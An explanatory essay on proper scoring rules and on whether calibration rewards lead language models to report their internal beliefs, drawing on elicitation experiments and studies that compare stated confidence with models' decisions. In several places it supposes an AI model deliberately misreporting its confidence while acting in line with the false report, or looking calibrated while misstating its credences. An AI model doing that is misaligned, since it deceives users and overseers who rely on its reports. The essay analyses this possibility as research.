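# Why proper scoring rewards do not guarantee that a model reports its internal beliefs

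## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee, and on what assumptions?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast using the reported probability and what then happened. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that by the 1970s such rules were used in meteorology, economics and psychology, and that Leonard Savage had made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

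More recently, researchers have started using these rules to train language models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for instance, a model answers a question, writes down a number for its confidence, and earns a reward that depends on both. A model trained this way may not report what it believes, even if the reward makes honest reporting optimal. The theorem behind proper scoring rules concerns a forecaster who already has a belief and chooses a report to maximize the expected score. Training instead changes a model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

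### The definition

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A forecaster reports a probability distribution P, the outcome x occurs, and the forecaster receives the score S(P, x). S(P, Q) denotes the average score of the report P when outcomes follow the distribution Q. The rule S is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so a forecaster who believes Q maximizes their expected score by reporting Q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that gives every report the same score is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives the forecaster no reason to be honest.

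For a single claim that turns out true or false, let q be the reported probability and let o be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The two rules that come up most are:

- the Brier score, (q − o)²
- the logarithmic score, log q if the claim is true and log(1 − q) if it is false

The Brier score is a loss, so lower is better, while a higher logarithmic score is better. Both conventions appear in the literature. Negating the Brier score turns it into a reward.

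### Why honesty minimises the expected Brier score

Suppose a forecaster has credence p in a claim, meaning that p is the probability she herself assigns to it, and reports q. By her own lights the claim is true with probability p, which costs her (1 − q)², and false with probability 1 − p, which costs her q². Her expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The second term, p(1 − p), comes from her uncertainty and does not depend on her report. So the honest report is the unique best one, whatever p is.

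The logarithmic rule works too. Its expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and hence q = p. Plenty of natural-looking rules fail, though. Take the absolute error |q − o|, which looks like a harmless simplification of the Brier score. Here are the expected losses for someone with a credence of 0.7 (with the logarithmic score's sign flipped to make it a loss, and natural logarithms):

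| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the best move for someone who is 70% sure is to claim certainty.

There are infinitely many proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery show that, under mild conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function. This curve gives an honest reporter's expected score at each possible belief. For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against belief is a straight line that touches the curve where belief and report are equal. Elsewhere the line lies below the curve, and the gap is the expected score a dishonest reporter loses. The size of the gap depends on the curve, so properness determines where the optimum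 is but says very little about how much a reporter loses by deviating from it. The Brier score is quite flat near the optimum. Someone who believes 0.7 but reports 0.6 loses only 0.01 points in expected score.

The derivation also doesn't require p, the forecaster's own probability, to be accurate. Someone who is 95% sure of a false claim expects to score best by reporting 95%, and will then score very badly. The rule encourages an honest report, meaning one that matches her belief, but that report is truthful, in the sense of matching the world, only if the belief is accurate.

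### What the derivation takes for granted

Call someone to whom the argument fully applies an ideal reporter. Such a reporter meets five conditions:

1. She has a credence in the claim before she reports.
2. She understands how the score depends on the report, at least well enough to find the best one.
3. She chooses the report, and chooses it for the sake of the expected score.
4. She values the score linearly: twice the points are worth twice as much to her.
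5. She has no other stake in the outcome or in the report.

The guarantee also requires that somebody eventually observe whether the claim was true. *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2018) lists observable outcomes and linear valuation (which economists call "risk neutrality") as the two main assumptions of the method.

The fifth condition is stricter than necessary in one respect. Suppose a forecaster gets a bonus if the event happens, perhaps because she owns shares that would rise. If she values money linearly, the bonus adds the same expected amount to every report she could make, so the honest one remains the best. A stake in the report itself can change which report is best. If she earns an extra 0.2q for sounding confident, on top of a Brier reward, her best report becomes p + 0.1. Reputation can create a similar incentive. Carvalho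 and colleagues cite a 1983 observation by Friedman that economic forecasters with a reputation to protect tend to stay near the consensus, while those with a reputation to build tend to exaggerate their differences from it.

### What people do when the conditions fail

Economists pay experimental subjects by proper scoring rules to learn what the subjects believe, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how people report under these rules. Most of it concerns the last two conditions.

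A risk-averse forecaster prefers a safer payment to a riskier one with the same average. On a yes/no question, she will therefore report a probability closer to 50% than she believes, giving up a little expected score to narrow the difference between her payments in the two cases. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, work out the exact distortion when the payment is a + b log q and the forecaster's utility has a constant degree of risk aversion α. Her best report then has odds equal to the odds she believes raised to the power 1/(1 + αb). With αb = 1 that is a square root, so a belief of 70% becomes a report of about 60%. Smaller payments (a lower b) reduce the distortion in this case, but for some other common utility functions it stays the same however small the payments are.

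When forecasters are risk averse, having a stake in the event or being able to bet on it also distorts their reports. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, show that a forecaster who gets a bonus if the event happens reports a lower probability, because a lower report earns a better score if the event doesn't happen and so insures her against missing the bonus. If she can instead bet on the event at odds of k to 1, her best report is 1/(1 + k) over a whole range of beliefs. Within that range, a change in her belief changes her bet but not her report, so the report doesn't reveal where in the range her belief lies.

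In one experiment, 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso each considered 30 events about the roll of two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they picked a row from a table of payments that followed a quadratic rule (the Brier score turned into a payment). One group did only this. The other six groups faced payments ten times as large, imaginary payments, a small or large bonus if the event happened, or a side bet at one of two rates.

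In the basic version, people reported probabilities too close to 50%. Larger payments made this worse. Imaginary payments gave less biased but noisier answers. The bonuses pushed reports down, especially for likely events, and so did the side bets. The effects were mostly in the direction the theory predicted, but their sizes often didn't match. With the more generous side bet, reports should have crossed the true probabilities at 25%, but they crossed a little above 40%. Dice suit this kind of test because the experimenter knows the correct probability. The participants may not always have known it, and the biases were larger for events whose probabilities were harder to work out.

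Adjusting the payments for a person's attitude to money doesn't fully solve the problem either, because many people also overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones when they choose. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows that such a person reports the distorted weight instead of her belief, even under a rule fitted exactly to her utility function. For example, if she treats a 70% chance as though it were 60%, she reports 60%.

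A popular fix, proposed by Hossain and Okui (2013) in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, is to reward a better score with a higher probability of winning a fixed prize. Honesty is then optimal for anyone who wants the best chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They showed undergraduates in Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, told them the chance, such as eight in ten, that a random draw would select the red one, and asked them to report that chance. A report of q gave a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. All the students heard that accurate reporting would maximise their chance of winning, but only some saw the actual chances that each report gave.

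Among students who saw the payoff numbers, 41.5% of reports differed from the stated chance, compared with 21.7% among those who didn't. The extra false reports leaned towards 50%. In a third group, which learned the payoffs gradually through feedback, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and found the same shift towards 50%.

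One reason for the false reports is that the quadratic rule penalizes small misreports only slightly. With a true chance of 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time and a report of 70% wins 83% of the time. Some participants said afterwards that reporting 50% secures a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up. This is correct, but it is worse than the 84% chance from an honest report when the true chance is 80%. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning cut false reports to 32.5%, so misunderstanding probably explains some of the effect but not all of it.

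Carvalho and colleagues consider risk neutrality an acceptable assumption for computational agents, since people can program them to be risk neutral. That seems reasonable, and it suggests that a language model could avoid the problems that economists worry about most. However, the first three conditions are doubtful for a language model. The Pittsburgh students met them with little difficulty because they had the right probability on the screen, many could see the payoffs, and they deliberately moved a slider to a number of their choice.

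### How a language model comes to state a confidence

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing a token from that distribution, adding it to the text, and repeating. To get the model's stated confidence, a researcher asks it to end its answer with a number between 0 and 1. The model produces that number, such as "0.7", the same way it produces any other text. The stated confidence is distinct from the probabilities the network assigns to the tokens of its answer, and the two can disagree. It is a separate question which quantity inside the network, if any, should be called a credence.

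Trainers apply a scoring rule during reinforcement learning. In the standard setting, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes, the model is a "policy" that turns each prompt into a distribution over possible outputs. The trainers choose a reward function that assigns a number to each output, and training aims for the highest average reward over a set of prompts. In practice, the training program samples outputs, computes their rewards, and adjusts the network's parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which never penalizes a wild guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* subtracts a Brier score from this reward, and *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination. The scoring happens outside the model, which doesn't need to see the formula. The forecaster in the derivation compares the expected scores of different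 reports, but nothing in training requires the model to do so.

### Measuring how good the numbers are

Work on model confidence often uses three terms. Calibration means that reported probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the claims given 70% are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from calibration. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, then average the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its number of answers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

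Say a model answers ten questions. On five easier ones it gets four right, and on five harder ones it gets two right. Compare three ways in which it might state its confidence:

| Confidence on easier / harder questions | ECE | AUROC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 / 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

In the first row the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, which average to 0.15. For the AUROC, six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24.

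The second row is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad, like a weather forecast that gives the long-run average chance of rain every day. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharper forecasts put probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The third row scores best because the Brier score rewards both. But all of these figures are calculated from ten stated numbers and whether each of the ten answers was right. A model could get the third row's score by reporting a credence, or by having learned that 0.8 goes with one sort of question and 0.4 with the other.

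## What could count as a language model's internal belief?

A stated confidence can be honest only if the model has something for it to match. Researchers have looked for that something in five main places. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain several of the methods with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. Suppose a model answers "David Fincher". The candidates for its belief in that answer are:

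- the token probability of the answer: the probability the network gives to "David", multiplied by the probability it then gives to "Fincher"
- the probability of "True": a researcher shows the model the claim that Fincher directed the film, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of the token "True"
- the frequency of the answer: the researcher asks the question 100 times and counts how often the model names Fincher
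- a value decoded from activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output: a probe (a small separate classifier) turns them into a probability
- the belief implied by choices: the researcher offers the model bets or decisions at different odds and works out which probability would make sense of its choices

These can all come apart. Say the model begins its answer with "David" with probability 0.80 and continues with "Fincher" with probability 0.98. With probability 0.15 it begins with "The", as in "The director was David Fincher", and nearly all of those answers name Fincher too. The full set of numbers, which are invented for illustration, might look like this:

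| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Token probability of "David Fincher" | 0.78 |
| Frequency of Fincher over many samples | 0.93 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.88 |
| Probe on activations | 0.70 |
| Choices | between 0.80 and 0.90 |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 |

The first two rows differ only because there is more than one way to write the right answer. The other differences are harder to dismiss, because the probability of "True" comes from a different prompt, the probe's output depends on its training examples, and the model's choices depend on how much it favours each outcome as well as how likely it thinks that outcome is.

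A user can also shift some of these numbers without changing the model. The temperature setting divides the network's raw scores before the software converts them into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a 0.88 probability of "True" at temperature 1 becomes 0.73 at temperature 2 and 0.98 at temperature 0.5. Keeling and Street argue that a credence, if the model has one, belongs to the model and shouldn't depend on the user's settings. They suggest using temperature 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from the full distribution instead of only the likeliest tokens. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies track a credence. They also point out that a token probability concerns which token comes next, whereas a credence concerns whether something is true. A single stated confidence is also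 only one random draw, so the next run might produce 0.85.

### Is there a belief to find?

Some sceptics hold that language models don't believe anything because they only predict sequences of tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system earns that reward. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A network could likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. They take this hypothesis seriously but accept that it may be false.

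Keeling and Street are more doubtful. They use "credence" to mean a mental state that helps cause behaviour. They consider it plausible that models have such states but think the evidence is inconclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence, since training teaches it to imitate how people talk. Probes do better than chance at predicting from activations whether a sentence is true, so the activations contain information about truth. But that information could belong to some state other than belief, such as a desire that happens to correlate with truth, and even if it belongs to a belief, that belief may not come in degrees.

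On a less demanding view, called interpretationism, a system has particular beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Behavioural tests could then establish whether a model has a given belief, whereas under Keeling and Street's concept of credence they could only make it more or less likely that it does.

If the sceptic is right, the first condition for an ideal reporter fails. The model has no credence for a scoring rule to elicit, so its reports are neither honest nor dishonest. This might not matter to a developer who only wants calibrated numbers, but developers can check calibration only on questions with known answers. As Keeling and Street note, researchers who work on honesty have long worried that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Anyone who relies on the model's numbers for other questions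 needs some reason to think that they draw on the same information as its answers and actions, whether or not that information is called a belief.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the network for a representation that marks sentences as true or false, or as likely to some degree. They see no way to use the economists' method, which would be to pay the model by its Brier score, because a language model can't receive money and it is unclear whether it would care about it. A representation is more belief-like the better it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these standards for internal representations, but they are also useful for testing the other candidates for a model's beliefs.

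Accuracy means that the values should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If they represent degrees of belief, they should score well under a strictly proper scoring rule, used here to test the measurement rather than to reward honesty. The reason for requiring accuracy is that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if true ones help explain its success. Any of the five candidates could pass, but passing doesn't prove much because testers need claims with settled answers, and on such claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes from 2023 that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When the researchers added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

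A coherent measure of belief gives a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, doesn't change when the claim is reworded, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Token probability does badly by this standard because it depends on wording and exists only for answers, not for arbitrary claims. Counting answers by meaning removes the dependence on the answer's wording, but not on the question's. The probability of "True" and the stated confidence are available for any claim that fits in a prompt, but nothing forces either to be consistent across claims.

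In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked one kind of consistency in the probabilities that models stated for medical cases. The probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is to be present or absent. The models' probabilities typically violated this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical model fitted to the true probabilities. Coherence alone can't identify a model's beliefs, because a probe could instead detect what most Westerners believe, which may be fairly coherent too.

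Uniformity requires that the same representation, read in the same way, work across subjects. A representation fails this requirement if the direction in the activations that stands for "true" in geography stands for "false" in arithmetic. Measures taken from a model's output meet the requirement in a limited sense, because the researcher reads them the same way whatever the topic.

The use standard requires the representation to guide what the model does. Token probability meets this standard for the answer itself, because the software samples the answer from it. Beliefs inferred from choices are tied to behaviour by construction. A probe alone is not evidence of use, because it may detect information that the network never uses. The probability of "True" and the stated confidence come from separate prompts, and only experiments can show whether they are related to the model's other behaviour.

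### Do actions reveal more than the stated probability?

Yamin and colleagues designed a test, using only a model's outputs, of whether the model acts on the probability it states. They ask the model for a probability in a given case, then present the same case in a separate conversation and ask it to act. If the stated probability is the belief behind the action, then among cases with the same stated probability, the action should not help predict the truth. Suppose a model gives each of a group of patients a 30% chance of heart disease. If the patients it diagnoses as ill have the disease more often than those it diagnoses as healthy, its decisions draw on information that the 30% leaves out.

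We can make this argument without knowing the model's preferences. If an agent roughly maximises expected utility, the facts of the case affect its action only through its belief about the illness. Once that belief is fixed, any remaining variation in its actions is noise that carries no information about the patient. This holds for any preferences over actions and outcomes, and for agents that make random errors or favour a default action. It would fail if preferences could depend directly on the details of the case, but then we could explain any behaviour without beliefs.

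The experiment used four diagnostic tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used expert-built probability models of feverish and crying children. For each task the researchers sampled 200 cases, with five repetitions. They tested three language models: GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

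All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help. To measure how much information was missing from the stated probabilities, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action cut the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three settings. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal effort, the confidence interval for the average reduction included zero.

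Two innocent explanations could account for part of this. A model that acts on an estimate of 34% but rounds its report to 30% would fail the test. A model that reaches a slightly different estimate in each conversation would also fail, even if both reports were honest, because each estimate would contain some information the other lacks.

A second test matters because a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first one. It checks whether choices shift towards the actions that make more sense if the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and one (Llama on fever) clearly failed the test. The other six were consistent with choices that never moved the wrong way but sometimes didn't move.

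Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about preferences, such data can test only these two conditions. A model that meets both behaves like some near-rational agent that believes what it reports. It could still be misreporting deliberately if it were sophisticated enough to act in line with its false reports.

The same study told models that their probabilities would be evaluated by squared error. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports about as much as asking again did, but it changed Llama's considerably more. So mentioning a proper scoring rule in the prompt either made little difference or changed the reports in a way that a stable belief wouldn't explain.

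### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats belief as a hidden quantity that everything a model outputs reflects imperfectly. The study gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the social deduction game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which condition of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rougher judgment of likelihood, and 13 for a yes/no decision.

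Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. Someone who values points linearly should make the same choice when told to act if the probability exceeds one third, when offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, and when given a penalty table in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

The statistical model assumes that each case has one hidden number between 0 and 1, and that every answer depends on it through a simple increasing curve. After fitting the curves on some cases, the researchers took new ones, inferred the hidden number from some of the answers, and predicted the rest. For the most capable language models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where 50% is chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions also stayed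 accurate on a domain or style of question that the researchers had left out of the fitting, which makes it less likely that the curves had just picked up quirks of particular prompts.

The researchers then checked how much of this a single stated probability captures. They compared predictions based on all the other answers with predictions based on the stated probability alone, counting only performance above chance. For example, if the first ranked cases correctly 90% of the time and the second 87%, with chance at 50%, the stated probability would capture 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. For the best models, the actual figure was over 90%.

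This is the most encouraging result so far for anyone who wants to infer a model's belief from its stated confidence. It is compatible with the failures that Yamin and colleagues found, since a report can summarise most of what drives behaviour and still leave something out. However, ranking would not reveal whether a model had halved every probability before reporting it, because the cases would stay in the same order, and the fitted curves would adjust for the halving. The result therefore concerns how much information the report carries, and even a very informative report may not be the number that the model acts on.

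The matched decisions test the numbers more directly. Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden probability at which each model switched from no to yes, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. Of three representative models, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, followed the instructions most closely, and its threshold hardly changed with the framing of the decision. Weaker models departed from the stated thresholds, and often switched to yes only at a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet.

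If a model reasons before it answers, its belief may be partly a product of that particular run, so two conversations about the same patient can end with different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reports on a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This makes the second innocent explanation of Yamin and colleagues' result a serious one.

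Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Comparing reports with the point where decisions switch

Squared error lets us compare a reported probability and a set of decisions on the same scale. Suppose someone must say yes or no to a claim, with a penalty of τ for a false alarm and 1 − τ for a miss. Yes is the better choice exactly when the claim's probability is at least τ. Now suppose she reports p and makes this decision for every τ from 0 to 1, as if p were the probability. If the claim is false, she receives a penalty of τ for each threshold up to p, which adds up to p²/2. If it is true, she receives a penalty of 1 − τ for each threshold above p, which adds up to (1 − p)²/2. Doubling these totals gives the Brier score. Reporting a probability under the Brier rule is therefore equivalent to making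 a whole range of yes/no decisions at once, and an ideal reporter's decisions should switch exactly at her reported number.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to compare elicited beliefs with those revealed by decisions. They gave models tables of past cases, with up to five yes/no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case whose true probability they had fixed in advance. One prompt asked for a probability, explained the quadratic scoring rule and said that an honest report has the highest expected score. Nine others asked for a yes/no decision, with costs set so that yes was the better choice only if the probability exceeded a threshold. The thresholds ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A model that says yes at thresholds up to 0.6 and no from 0.7 onwards reveals a belief between 0.6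 and 0.7.

Sometimes no such point exists. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 switched its decision at most once in every case. With reasoning turned off, it switched at most once in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features. For Qwen 3.6 without reasoning, the figure was 71% with no features and 45% with five. In the remaining cases, the model's decisions went back and forth, and no single probability could explain them.

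When a model's decisions showed a clear switch, reported and revealed beliefs matched more closely for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all with reasoning, than for Llama 4 or Qwen. This comparison makes the weaker models look better than they should, because it excludes the cases where their decisions were incoherent.

A mismatch between a model's report and its decision can also mean that the model is bad at applying costs. To check this, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose the right action with reasoning, but did so only 87% to 90% of the time without it. Some of the mismatch without reasoning may therefore come from errors in applying costs rather than from the model's beliefs. Sun and colleagues also don't assume that a reported probability is the model's true belief.

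### Does internal confidence drive abstention?

Unlike these tests, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) intervenes inside the network. It studies when models decline to answer, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Before the models were given an option to abstain, their confidence was measured in two ways, by the token probability of the chosen answer and by a verbal rating that the model gave in a separate pass after seeing its own answer. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of which is now at the frontier.

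GPT-4o's raw token probabilities were far too extreme and had to be rescaled with a temperature of 4.1 to match its accuracy. With two options, this rescaling turns a probability of 0.999 into 0.84. The rescaled values also predicted abstention better than the raw ones did. This counts somewhat against the suggestion that temperature 1 is the natural setting for reading a model's credence.

When researchers added a fifth option for questions without a clearly correct answer, GPT-4o abstained by choosing it 57% of the time. Its earlier token confidence predicted these choices, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or features of its wording. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. When the prompt instead set an explicit confidence threshold, abstention rose with the threshold, but the threshold didn't match the scale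 of token confidence. At 80% token confidence, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when told to use a threshold of about 46%.

For the causal test, the researchers took the difference between Gemma's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7% when pushed towards high confidence. Using a statistical breakdown, they attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers.

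The intervention clearly changes behaviour, but it may not act on a belief about the answer. The researchers picked the high- and low-confidence questions using the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the resulting direction may partly encode a readiness to abstain. The breakdown has a similar problem. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so explaining its choice by a shift in probability from "abstain" to an answer is nearly circular.

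The verbal ratings were worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet in all four models each measure helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. In Gemma, probes could predict both measures from the activations just before the answer, and much of what they predicted about one was absent from the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state. If so, a model's stated confidence could agree well with one signal that guides its behaviour and poorly with another, and an instruction to report "the" internal belief wouldn't specify which signal it should match.

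## Does a scoring reward depend on what the model believes?

A scoring reward depends only on the confidence the model wrote and whether its answer was right. The formula doesn't include token probabilities, activations or anything else inside the model that might count as its belief. If two models give the same answers to the same questions with the same written confidences, they earn the same reward, even if their internal states differ.

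As in the earlier example of the ten questions, one model might copy an internal estimate into its output while another has learned to write 0.9 for famous films and 0.5 for obscure ones. If the first model's estimates on the training questions happen to be 0.9 for the famous films and 0.5 for the obscure ones, both models give the same reports and get the same reward. Training may still tend to produce one of them for some other reason, perhaps because it is easier to learn.

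Networks with the same behaviour can differ this much inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The evolved network built the picture from fairly clean, reusable parts, while the other split the picture's regularities into disconnected pieces that interfered with one another. This is a toy task, and a difference in representation isn't necessarily a difference in belief. Still, even a complete record of the outputs did not determine the internals, and the trainers of a language model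 see only its outputs on the training questions.

### The RLCR reward and its theorem

*Beyond Binary Rewards* calls its method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let c be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

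The theorem behind the method has two parts. First, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. Second, among answers whose stated confidence equals p, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. The second part needs a proof because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

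For this particular reward, the proof is short. The correctness term is worth p on average, and the expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as before. The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any probability p that the answer is correct, the best stated confidence is q = p. The expected reward is then p², so answers that are more likely to be correct earn more on average. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.49 if the stated confidence is 0.7, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns nothing.

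*Beyond Binary Rewards* also proves a more general version, in which a correct answer earns a bonus λ and any proper scoring rule supplies the penalty. The calibration part always holds because the bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence q. The correctness part holds only if, at every q, the penalty for a correct answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by at most λ. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The logarithmic score fails because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as q approaches 0. With a bonus of 1, an answer with a 10% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.1 has an expected reward of about −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 has a reward of 0.

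### What does p stand for?

The calibration part of the RLCR theorem looks just like the derivation for a human forecaster, except that p is the true probability that the answer is correct, not the forecaster's credence. The theorem would therefore also hold for a system with no beliefs.

However, according to a footnote in the paper, once the model has answered, its answer either matches the reference answer or doesn't, so the objective probability of a match is 0 or 1. Taken literally, this would make the best confidence always 0 or 1, and only an omniscient reporter could always know which. But a predictor with limited information or computing power may still have subjective uncertainty, as the footnote also notes.

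If p is the model's subjective uncertainty, the expected reward in the theorem is the reward that the model itself would expect, and the theorem describes an ideal reporter. The training program uses rewards based on whether answers were actually right or wrong, and never calculates the model's expectation.

It seems better to read p as the frequency of correct answers among all cases that are alike in everything the model's report could depend on. This frequency can take values between 0 and 1, and it matches what training averages over. But it measures the model's performance, and the model's own estimate of p could be too high or too low.

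Other theorems in this area also have expected correctness as their target. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the RLCR reward by averaging over thresholds for answering or abstaining, much as summing yes/no decisions over all thresholds gives the Brier score. They want models to be "honest communicators" instead of "good test-takers", yet the optimal confidence in their derivation is the expected correctness of the answer.

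*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities that a model gives to different confidence tokens. It proves that the best model puts all its probability on the token closest to the true chance of a correct answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) considers models that can write only certain values, such as multiples of 0.1. For rewards that meet two general conditions, the best value is the allowed value just above or just below the success probability. In both cases, a model at the optimum gives an accurate estimate of how often it is right, but concluding that the model believes this estimate requires a further argument.

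### Perfect calibration without sincerity

Suppose a model's internal signals distinguish two equally common kinds of question. The model answers one kind correctly 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but it writes a confidence of 0.7 after every answer.

The model is perfectly calibrated because 70% of its answers are right. But if the internal signals amount to credences of 0.9 and 0.5, every report misstates what the model believes. Calibration describes a whole set of reports, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

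The Brier score is in fact worse when this information is lost. Always reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 per question. Reporting 0.9 on one kind of question and 0.5 on the other gives average penalties of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17 overall. The more informative reports therefore earn a higher reward, but only by 0.04.

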